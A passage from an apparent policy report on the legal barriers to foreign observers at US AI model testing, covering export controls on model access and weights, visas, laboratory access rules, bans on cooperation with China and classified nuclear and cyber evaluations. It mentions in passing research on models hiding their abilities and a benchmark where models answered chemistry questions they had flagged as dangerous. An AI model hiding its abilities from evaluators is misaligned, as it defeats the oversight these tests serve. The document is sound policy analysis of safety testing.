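Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so an observer who types a few hundred prompts during a supervised test, with CAISI logging each one, will not copy the model that way. If a court accepted the distillation argument, that argument would support limits on how many questions she may ask and whether she may take the transcripts home, but would do little to justify barring her from prompting the model herself.

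Even those who doubt that access to a model is an export tend to agree that handing over its weights could be one. Harvard Law Review cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who regards the weights as "the actual technology item itself", and concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards and train it further, and no company can cut off their access.

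Rozenshtein has also suggested a narrower theory, that each answer a model gives may be technology if it contains information that a person needs to develop or make a controlled item. The theory works well for a single dangerous answer, which is clearly released because the user reads it. But it does not support the June letter, because the department imposed its requirement on the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build. Answers that nobody has asked for yet also provide, at most, potential access.

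Other statutes would not have been easier for the department to use. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, under a law that covers far more kinds of transaction than export law does. But that law bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. An executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology deals mainly with imports.

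### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the department had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access. Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm, reported the dismissal on July 31 in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The judge never ruled on whether access is an export, so the department remains free to try the same theory again.

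Congress may instead settle the question through the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill the month before. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, still lists it there, and no Senate vote had been reported by early December.

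Critics of the June letter cite the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. The bill is weak evidence of that, because members of Congress often propose to spell out powers that an agency believes it already has.

The bill's effect on observers would depend partly on where the model runs. The Congressional Research Service's summary, reproduced by CongressDocket, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. A foreign observer in Maryland who used a model running on a machine in the same building would probably fall outside that definition, but she would fall inside it if the model ran on its developer's servers in another state. The department could also add other forms of access by regulation. The power to control remote access would apply only where use of the item could pose a serious risk to national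 security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but an unreleased model with its safeguards off would be an obvious candidate.

The bill would matter as much for the American working in a Chinese laboratory. If she logs in to an unreleased American model from Shanghai and lets her hosts try it, this is probably not an export under the Bureau's old opinions, as long as they cannot download the model and receive no controlled technology from it. If the bill became law, the department could require a license for this.

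The interim rule of November 2026 covers access to chips, not AI models, although its title mentions remote access. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing power, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American-owned companies.

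These provisions do not require a license for a person to use a model. The Bureau wants to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power to train their own advanced models, which an observer running tests at CAISI would not be doing. Wiley reads the rule as materially narrowing the old position on cloud computing, but not entirely overturning it. Although the Bureau presented the rule as a tightening, its main effect on models was to remove 4E091, the only entry on the control list written for AI model weights.

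### What an observer could lawfully use or inspect

At level 2, no rule in force in early December 2026 requires a license merely because a foreign person uses an American model through an interface. The Chinese observer could type prompts into an unreleased model at CAISI under the same rules as the British official. CAISI would still have to screen the model's answers for controlled code and production methods.

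The dispute over whether using a model counts as a release of technology matters most for an employee of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy is on the Entity List, so CAISI may need a license to release even ordinary technology to her. If use does count as a release, CAISI could need a license before she uses the model at all. Otherwise, she can take part in the test as long as the model's answers contain nothing controlled.

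All of this could change quickly. The department needed only a letter to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic complied at once, before anyone had tested the letter in court. A company that received such a letter would be unlikely to let CAISI give a foreign visitor access to its model, even if its lawyers doubted the legal theory. With its June 26 letter, the department showed that it can make exceptions just as quickly. CAISI and the Bureau answer to the same secretary, so he could write an exception for named observers into any future letter. The exception would need to identify them as observers, because they would not be CAISI employees.

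At level 3, unpublished weights are probably still subject to the regulations, but now that 4E091 is gone, they have no entry of their own on the control list. Unless another entry covers them, they would fall into the lightly controlled EAR99 category, and CAISI could show them to a Chinese observer from an unlisted organization without a license. The cyber entries might cover a version that testers had specially trained to break into networks. The rules on weapons and military intelligence would still apply, though the company itself would probably refuse access first.

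The Bureau could close this gap without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests the Bureau could place models above some technical threshold in 0Y521, a holding category for items the control list does not yet cover. The Bureau could also send another letter, this time about weights. That letter would have a stronger legal basis than the June one, because handing over weights looks much more like a release than answering a prompt does.

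One level 3 task, checking the digital fingerprint of the weights, should remain possible under any of these changes. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from the weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so showing it to an observer reveals no technology. Reading the training code, however, is a release whatever happens to the rules on models, because it means inspecting source code. Whether it needs a license depends on what the code does and whom the observer works for.

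## Who may enter a US government laboratory, and which US agencies may work with China?

Even if CAISI has every export permission it needs for the Chinese observer, she still needs a visa and a badge, and the agency that hosts her must be free to work with her government. These requirements apply even if she will see only published models. No statute keeps Chinese officials out of CAISI, and the best-known ban on cooperation with China names other agencies. The rules are far stricter at the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff have knowledge that some of the most sensitive AI tests require.

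### Getting a badge at CAISI

CAISI follows the Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021), an order that covers every bureau in the department. The order defines a "visitor" as a foreigner who comes for 14 days or fewer in any twelve months, and a "guest" as one who stays longer. The department's summary page, *Foreign Access Management*, lists notice periods of 24 hours for a visitor and 30 days for a guest. The Chinese observer and the British official would both be guests. The order has special rules for citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, which do not include China.

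A Commerce Department employee with US citizenship must sponsor the guest and take responsibility for what the guest sees. A senior official at NIST must then endorse the request, and the department's security office decides whether to approve it. That office weighs the guest's citizenship and country of birth, the risks of the proposed access, and whether the visit needs an export license. The department also runs fingerprint, immigration and terrorist-watchlist checks. These mostly cover American records, so they would probably turn up little about someone who has spent her whole career in Beijing.

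The order suits a visiting researcher better than an inspector. The senior official must find that the visit provides "a tangible benefit to the mission success of the bureau", and the sponsor must limit the guest to information she needs for the visit described in the paperwork. If the paperwork describes a joint project on scoring methods, the sponsor has to keep her away from everything else, including the projects the Chinese government most wants to see. CAISI could avoid this by defining the visit as observation of its testing program, but the senior official would then have to find that being observed benefits NIST.

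A second restriction matters more at levels 2 and 3. Sponsors must take all reasonable steps to keep guests from seeing proprietary information, source code or anything else not meant for the public, unless the owner of the information authorizes the disclosure in writing. The unreleased models at CAISI mostly belong to companies, so a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give written permission before the British official or the Chinese observer could watch a test of its model. A company is more likely to give that permission to the British official.

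A guest is escorted or observed inside the laboratory until she has a federal identity credential, which can allow her to move around her assigned work area alone. The order reserves the standard credential for guests whose access lasts more than 179 days. A six-month posting exceeds that by only a day or two, so she might spend nearly all of it with an escort.

If the security office refuses her, she cannot appeal. NIST's senior official can appeal on the bureau's behalf to the department's director for security, who decides whether the benefits justify the risk. The head of the bureau can also ask the director to waive parts of the order. All of these decisions are made within the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary could admit an observer to CAISI without asking Congress, or keep her out without giving much of a reason.

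### The NIST restrictions of early 2026

In January and February 2026, staff at NIST began hearing of tighter limits on foreign researchers. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported a three-year cap on their stays, counted retroactively, and reviews by country. Researchers from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela would be reviewed first, in late March, and those from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain last. Scientists learned this by word of mouth, and some saw in a database that the end dates of their agreements had been moved up. NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve each agreement personally, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), which first reported the restrictions.

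The proposal met strong opposition. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to NIST that it would also restrict how industrial researchers could work with the agency. On March 6 Burkhardt emailed staff that there was no explicit ban on associates from any country and no mandated time limit. Burkhardt added that NIST was still reviewing its security protocols to match "evolving laws and guidance". Boulder Reporting Lab found that managers had stopped changing agreements but had not restored those already shortened.

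A three-year cap would not have affected an observer on a six-month posting, but a country review or the need for the director's personal signature might have. Access to CAISI could also change during an observer's stay. NIST's leadership told researchers of new limits without publishing them, withdrew them by email within about two months, and could do either again.

### The visa

A Chinese official visiting a US laboratory needs permission to enter the country as well as the building. One sent by Beijing on government duty would probably apply for an A-2 visa, which is for foreign government employees on official assignments. Immigration law exempts these applicants from most of the usual grounds for refusal, but not from the security grounds.

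One ground for refusing entry covers anyone whom a consular officer reasonably believes is coming to commit espionage or to break or evade US export law. An observer who plans to send technical reports home might seem to fit that description. An agreement specifying what she may report, with export permission for it, would largely resolve that concern, because she would no longer be evading export law. Another ground lets the government refuse a person whose entry could have serious adverse consequences for American foreign policy, but the government may not use it to exclude foreign officials merely for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States.

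The US bar on admitting members of the Chinese Communist Party applies to people who want to immigrate, so it does not exclude an observer who comes for a temporary stay.

Beijing might instead send a scientist from a university or research institute on a J-1 visa, the usual route for visiting researchers. She would then be subject to a proclamation that President Trump signed in May 2020. It suspends the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers on student and exchange visas if they have ties to bodies that support "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of turning civilian technology to military use. A researcher from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be an obvious candidate for refusal, given the academy's alleged defense work. The choice between a ministry official and an institute scientist therefore affects the visitor's visa as well as her export status.

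Even a valid visa only lets its holder ask for admission to the United States. According to the Commerce order, border officials make the final decision when the holder arrives.

### How the Energy Department decides

CAISI cannot run some tests alone. Testing whether a model reveals nuclear weapons design information requires people who know the designs, and they work for the Energy Department. In November 2024 NIST set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks, with members from that department and ten of its national laboratories.

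The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) took effect on March 31 and replaced the January 2021 version of the department's rules on foreign access. It covers remote access to the department's information as well as physical visits, so it would still apply if the observer joined a laboratory's test by video from Maryland.

The order classes some countries, China among them, as "countries of risk". If a person from one of these countries asks for access to a subject that the department's list of sensitive technologies marks as restricted, the request has to pass through several hands:

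1. The laboratory and the local head of the department's field office must both agree to pursue it. Without that agreement it goes no further.
2. The laboratory explains in writing how the access benefits the United States.
3. The department's counterintelligence office vets the person, and the order recommends filing 45 days ahead.
4. Senior program officials review the request, and an under secretary makes the final decision.

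These visitors can have access for at most two years, which is long enough for an observer. The order also lets an under secretary approve a whole category of requests at once, such as those under a government-to-government agreement. If an under secretary did this for a US-China observer agreement, each observer could skip much of this process.

The department also defines nationality more broadly than export law does. It counts a person as a national of a country of risk if he was born there, holds its citizenship, or works for or represents one of its organizations. If the British official was born in Shanghai and became British as a child, export officials would treat him as British, but the Energy Department would send him through the process for countries of risk.

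### The bar at the weapons laboratories

Three of the department's laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Section 3112 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 closed them to most Chinese visitors from April 15, 2025. In December 2025, Congress moved the text to a different part of the U.S. Code, where it appears as *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*. It forbids the secretary of energy from admitting any "citizen or agent" of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran to areas of these laboratories closed to the public. The same ban covers the plants that make nuclear weapons and sites that support the navy's nuclear propulsion.

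The word "agent" is broad enough to cover a Canadian working for the Chinese government. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, even if they hold another country's passport.

The secretary can waive the bar for one person at a time. At least 30 days before the visit, the secretary must certify to Congress that:

- admitting the person is in the national security interests of the United States
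- the visit will reveal no classified information or restricted data, the legal term for protected nuclear weapons information
- other relevant agencies have advised on reducing the risks
- the background review found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries

Under the second condition, a waiver could never admit the Chinese observer to a level 4 test. At best, it could let her into a room at Livermore where staff test a model on unclassified questions. The fourth condition depends on whether she reported her ties, so a former army researcher who disclosed that work on her form would not fail it, though the secretary might well refuse the waiver under the first condition.

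Two exceptions could matter more than the waiver. The law explicitly exempts people involved in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear material, although the Washington Times (2025) reported the opposite. It also exempts exchanges of information on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or other legally binding agreement to which the United States is a party. If Washington and Beijing signed a binding agreement on preventing AI from helping people build nuclear or biological weapons, observers sent under it would have a good claim to the second exception. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 probably does not qualify.

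The Energy Department's order describes a broader bar than the statute. The statutory bar applies only to facilities, or parts of them, that directly support the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency inside the department that runs the weapons program. A building at Livermore used only for civilian computing might fall outside it. The order instead describes an "absolute prohibition" on "any facility" of the three laboratories. Officials who follow the order would turn the observer away from that building, even though the law may allow her in. The department could fix this by amending its order.

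The current ban applies only to the weapons complex. The Chinese observer could in principle work at Argonne or Oak Ridge, national laboratories with some of the government's largest computers, if she passed the department's ordinary review. A bill called the GATE Act would close all 17 national laboratories to nationals of the four countries and Cuba, and revoke existing approvals, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The secretary could make an exception where the benefits outweigh the national security and economic risks, and would have to tell Congress within 30 days.

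Representative Pat Harrigan leads the GATE Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton backs its Senate companion. In a letter to the Energy Department, Cotton counted about 1,900 Chinese nationals on short visits to the laboratories in fiscal 2025 and 1,300 on long research assignments. About 2,100 more were employees. The bill was still new in August 2026. The annual defense act is the obvious way to pass it, since the current bar became law that way. In mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense act, but the Senate's had reached only the committee stage (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*), so there was still time to add provisions.

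### Where the bar came from

American and Chinese weapons scientists once visited each other with their governments' approval. From 1994, the three American weapons laboratories ran unclassified exchanges with China's weapons designers and other nuclear institutes on verifying arms control and securing nuclear material. In Beijing in 1998, the two sides jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for such material. The exchanges, which ended in 1999, are the closest precedent for posting American and Chinese observers in each other's AI institutes.

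In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox published the declassified version of its report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on seven US warheads, including the W-88, the most modern in the submarine force. It described the exchanges with American laboratories as one of the ways Chinese intelligence had gained access.

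Congress responded that October. The resulting law, an older text in the U.S. Code titled *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, required background reviews of visitors from countries on the department's sensitive list. It also imposed a moratorium on admitting them to nonpublic areas until the secretary had made certifications to Congress. The exchange program with China ended.

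The committee was right that the laboratories had been careless. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had found that two of them ran background checks on only about 5 percent of their visitors from sensitive countries. The committee's case against the exchanges was much weaker. It dated the theft of the W-88 information to between 1984 and 1992, before the formal exchange program began. In spring 1999 the intelligence community also concluded that China had obtained secrets by spying and that they had probably sped up its weapons work, but it could not determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from open sources and its own research. In December 1999 a group of scholars at Stanford, including a former director of Livermore, called the language of the committee's report inflammatory and some of its main allegations poorly supported.

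The crackdown also harmed the laboratories. A commission led by former deputy defense secretary John Hamre warned in 2002 that the department's security practices risked harming its science without making it much safer. The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, did further damage. The government held him in solitary confinement for about nine months, then dropped 58 of 59 charges, and the judge apologized.

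The same argument came up again over section 3112. The Biden administration said that the laboratories already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Energy Department also fought a wider proposal from the Senate Intelligence Committee, saying it would have a significant impact on the department's laboratories. Congress passed the narrower restriction. Officials who remember 1999 would have good reason to expect that one spying case, even a doubtful one, could end an observer program at every American laboratory.

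### Which agencies may cooperate with China

No general law bars US agencies from working with the Chinese government. The two countries have had an agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979, and in December 2024 they renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research. The American side kept critical and emerging technologies out of the agreement, so it offers little support for work on frontier AI. Congress and individual agencies have added more specific bans.

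| Rule | Whom it restricts | Does it bind CAISI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | NASA, the White House science office and the National Space Council | No |
| National Science Foundation ban (planned) | Universities and researchers who use the foundation's money | No |
| Justice Department data rule | Companies and individuals in the United States | Not when CAISI is doing official business |

#### The Wolf Amendment

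Representative Frank Wolf, a critic of China's human rights record, put his amendment into a spending law in 2011, and Congress has regularly renewed it since. It is part of the yearly act that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. The House took up the fiscal 2026 version of that act on January 8, according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

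In its usual wording, the amendment bars the three bodies from using their funds to plan or carry out any bilateral program with China or a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorizes it. A separate clause bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Neither ban applies if the body certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of passing on technology or information with security or economic implications, and that it will not involve officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations. The body must send the certification to Congress and the FBI 30 days before the activity.

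NIST gets its money from the same act, but the amendment does not name it, so CAISI may host the observer. The ban does apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios directs. It covers planning and designing a bilateral program as well as running one, so his staff could not simply draft the terms of an observer exchange with Chinese officials. An observer program that several countries ran together might avoid the ban, because the amendment covers only bilateral work.

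In May 2011, weeks after the first ban became law, the science office's director met Chinese officials at two dialogues in Washington. The Government Accountability Office found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on them. But the Justice Department had already concluded that Congress could not use the ban to stop the president from choosing the science office to conduct diplomacy. Agencies follow the Justice Department on such questions, so talks about an observer agreement are probably safe. A standing program that the science office helped to run would be harder to defend as diplomacy.

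NASA has sometimes applied the ban more broadly than the text requires. In 2013 one of its centers turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets around other stars. Wolf himself wrote that the law did not require this, and NASA reversed the decision. In 2023 NASA used the certification route to let American researchers apply for moon samples that a Chinese probe had brought back. In September 2025 the agency barred Chinese citizens with US visas from its buildings and networks, which the amendment also does not require.

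#### The National Science Foundation's ban

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced its own ban in a letter of July 8, 2026. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* describes a plan to stop funding work with organizations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. Under the plan, lead researchers on NSF grants could not hold positions at these organizations or take research funding from them. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) described this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

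The foundation intends the ban to start in fiscal 2027, which began in October, but research groups were still trying to change the plan in December. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that the foundation has dropped some of its most controversial proposals, and that the groups warn the remaining limits could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

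CAISI does not depend on the foundation's grants, but some of the academics who work with it do. A professor who uses such a grant to study how models hide their abilities could not work on that study with an observer from a listed body such as the Beijing Academy. She could still work with the observer on a separate project that CAISI paid for.

#### The Justice Department's data rule

Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China and five other countries, or people under their control, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The rule covers genetic, biometric, health, financial and location data, as well as some personal identifiers, and sets a threshold for each. For example, it applies to the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000. It covers some data about government personnel and sites in any amount.

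An observer might see such data in a biological test set, or in conversation logs that a company gives CAISI after an incident. The rule exempts the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors and transactions under an agreement with it. CAISI could therefore show the observer the logs without breaking this rule, although privacy law would still apply.

A company that dealt with the observer directly, without a government agreement, would have to look at the rule more carefully. The rule generally treats anyone physically in the United States as a US person, even a Chinese citizen, unless the Justice Department has individually designated them. It does not treat the observer's employer in Beijing as a US person. The company could breach the rule if it arranged to send the logs to her ministry or knew that she would pass them on.

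## Can a foreign observer see classified AI tests?

Once a test is classified, a Chinese observer must leave the room, whatever visa, badge or export license she holds, though a British official can sometimes stay. Level 4 is the hardest to open to foreign observers because the rules depend on whether Washington trusts a person, and usually her government too, to keep a secret. At the lower levels, a willing official can often find a license or waiver that lets a Chinese national in. The classification rules also have exceptions, but most are meant for friendly governments. A president could override most of these rules on his own authority, but not the statute that protects nuclear weapons data.

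### Which AI tests are classified

CAISI's own tests are unclassified. NIST renamed the center CAISSI in 2026, but much of its published work still carries the old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, mainly of cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons, and to coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

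Those agencies do the classified work, sometimes on the same models. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often hand over models with their safeguards weakened or removed. Experts from other agencies take part in the evaluations through the task force NIST set up in 2024.

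A memorandum from Biden's White House set out this division of labor in October 2024, giving the unclassified tests to CAISI's predecessor, the classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), and all tests for nuclear risks to the Energy Department. Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced it, orders the NSA and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". It does not specify which agency tests for nuclear, biological or chemical risks, and the agencies seem to have kept roughly to the old arrangement.

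**Cyber.** Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure how well models can attack computer systems. The NSA director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency had taken a key role in the program by August. The test questions are probably secret because they would reveal which attacks the NSA knows about and which defenses it expects to fail.

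The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the classified nuclear testing of AI models, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The tests are secret because testers check the models' answers against real nuclear weapon design information. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believes no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before.

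Only some biological and chemical tests are classified. CAISI asks models unclassified questions, and Biden's memorandum also ordered classified evaluations, with a pilot project at the Energy Department. It asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. A Chinese official who learned that American scientists were secretly asking a model how to spread a pathogen could easily make that mistake, so the United States might also want a foreign observer present.

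Americans without clearances cannot check the classified tests either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centers, whose staff already work in secure facilities, assess the standards. As of September 10, the White House had not published the voluntary framework that goes with the tests, a month after finalizing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

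### Executive Order 13526: who may have access

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, still sets the basic US rules for classifying information. Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reproduces the text. An official may classify information if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weaknesses in American systems and weapons of mass destruction. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items don't. A set of textbook questions picked by weapons designers might qualify, because the selection would show what they consider important.

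A person needs three things to see classified information:

- a finding by an agency head, or someone the head has designated, that she is eligible
- a signed nondisclosure agreement
- a need to know the particular information for authorized government work

The nondisclosure agreement would defeat the purpose of the Chinese observer's posting, since she would be promising not to tell Beijing what she saw.

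A president could waive all of these rules alone, because they rest on an executive order. In a 1988 case about a Navy worker's clearance, the Supreme Court said the president's control over access to classified information comes mainly from the Constitution. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal employees, including CAISI testers, to knowingly give classified information to a foreign government's representative unless the president or the head of their agency has specifically authorized it.

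### Executive Order 12968: clearances for foreigners

The U.S. Code directs the president to set procedures for access to classified information, and President Clinton did so in Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995). The order reserves security clearances for US citizens. Section 2.6 makes an exception, called limited access, for foreign employees with special expertise. An agency may use it only for a specific project and only if it has compelling reasons related to its mission. Investigators must be able to examine the employee's last ten years. The employee may not see anything more sensitive than what the United States has decided it can release to their country.

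The order counts people assigned to an agency as employees, so a seconded observer might meet that requirement, but she would fail the others. American investigators cannot interview her former colleagues in Beijing, and the US government releases practically nothing classified to China. An agency head may make exceptions to further substantial national security interests, but the commerce secretary would ordinarily need the consent of the NSA or the Energy Department before showing her their classified information.

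The president could also waive this order on his own, and the statute behind it allows him to make exceptions. Even then, a clearance would not work for an observer who reports home, because it would oblige her to keep what she learned secret from other governments, including her own. She would need a decision to release the information to her government.

### The National Disclosure Policy: sharing with governments

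For classified military information, that decision comes under the National Disclosure Policy, which rests on a directive from President Nixon in 1971. A committee of the Defense Department, the State Department and the armed services decides how sensitive the information released to each country may be, by category. Officials must also find that:

- the release fits American foreign policy and military security
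- the other government will protect the information about as well as the United States does
- the United States will gain at least as much as it gives away

Intelligence follows separate rules under the director of national intelligence, and some of the NSA's cyber tests would probably fall under those instead.

Nothing suggests that China is eligible for any category. The committee or the secretary of defense can approve an exception, and the president could order a release alone. But the president cannot override a related limit in a 1999 law, which forbids the Pentagon to hold exchanges with China's People's Liberation Army that would create a national security risk by exposing certain subjects, including classified information and Defense Department laboratories. A Chinese civilian would therefore have a better chance of access than a military officer.

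### The Atomic Energy Act: nuclear weapons data

A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, protects "restricted data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them, and some information on nuclear energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official having to classify it. Under Executive Order 13526, the act continues to govern this information.

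The United States can share restricted data with another country only under an agreement for cooperation. The president must determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defense without putting it at unreasonable risk. He then sends the agreement to Congress, and it can take effect after 60 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which he could veto. For weapons design information, the other country must also be contributing substantially to mutual defense with the United States. China does not meet that condition. The two countries' 2015 agreement for civil nuclear cooperation rules out transfers of restricted data.

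One more promising route dates from 1994, when Congress allowed agreements to share restricted data with other countries, including non-allies, if the data is needed to verify a treaty, account for warheads and fissile material, or set international standards for classifying such data. If the United States and China concluded a treaty to stop AI from spreading nuclear weapons designs, the president might be able to share the data needed to verify it. A summit statement would probably not count as a treaty. A test that revealed real design information would also be hard to defend as necessary, since the treaty's purpose would be to stop such information from spreading.

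A president cannot waive the act on his own, but he can negotiate an agreement if he follows the procedure. He could press the Energy Department to declassify the data, but the act allows this only for data that can be published without undue risk. Declassification would also give everyone access to the answer key, not just the one observer.

The act also poses a risk in unclassified tests. If a model in CAISI's offices gave a correct, unpublished detail of a warhead, the government would probably treat its output as restricted data, even if no official had written it. It is unsettled how far the act covers information that people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. CAISI would be wise to keep nuclear weapons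 questions out of any test that either observer watches.

### Why the British official can sometimes stay

Britain has the agreements these rules require. The 2024 memorandum between the two AI institutes gives no access to classified information, but Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946 and have had a general agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 1961. The British government vets its official and confirms his clearance to the American host. The American agency then decides whether the information can be released to Britain and whether he needs it.

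The United States and Britain signed a mutual defense agreement in 1958 that meets the Atomic Energy Act's requirement for sharing nuclear data. They amended it in 2024 so that it no longer needs periodic renewal. Officials would still have to decide whether the agreement covers an AI test, and the British government might find it easier to send someone from its nuclear weapons program than from the AI Security Institute. American officials can also mark a result as closed to all foreigners, so even a British observer might have to leave for part of a test.

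No comparable agreement covers the Chinese observer. Trump could admit her to a classified cyber test next week with a written order, but every agency involved would lack the usual assurances about what would happen to the information afterwards.

### Working around the classified room

Hosts could give the observer an **unclassified summary**. Testers would run the classified test without her, then write a page she could take home. They might report, for example, that the model gave no useful help beyond what a determined person could find in a library. The NNSA has done something similar for a company. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff tested Claude models for a year in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs at a level Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

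Anthropic could try the list out on its own model, but the observer could not do that with a summary. She would not learn what the testers asked, how hard they pushed the model, or which results they left out. She would get even the summary only if officials were willing to publish it. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for this to be reversed (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI has since published news about a Chinese model released in August, but this does not show that it has resumed publishing its findings on American models.

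A parallel unclassified test would give the observer something to check. The hosts would run the same model on questions that contain no secrets while she watched the whole exercise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026) describes a possible template. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models also tended to answer questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. An observer could report all of that to Beijing without seeing anything classified.

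Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. If the observer took them home, the Americans would have to assume that Chinese companies had them, so the two sides would probably need to write a new set together and use it once. A larger weakness is that she would learn only how the model does on substitutes for the real questions. The Americans could privately compare the two sets of scores and tell her how closely they match, but she would have to take their word for it. Substitutes barely work for nuclear weapons, because a tester who confirms that a model's design detail is right gives away the secret.

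The third option is **separate areas**. The observer works in the unclassified part of the institute, and the classified work happens elsewhere, where she cannot go. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, since much of the classified work already takes place at other agencies, but it also leaves the biggest gap. A government that wanted to disguise forbidden research as safety work would do it in the classified area, and she would have no way to tell. The hosts could narrow the gap by letting her record the digital fingerprint of each model that goes in, the hours it spends there and the computing power it uses. If a model went in for a two-day test and stayed for three months, she could at least ask why. Arms inspectors have used similar methods under managed access. Chinese rules on state secrets would keep an American observer in China out of classified areas too.

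### Why vetting staff does not solve the problem

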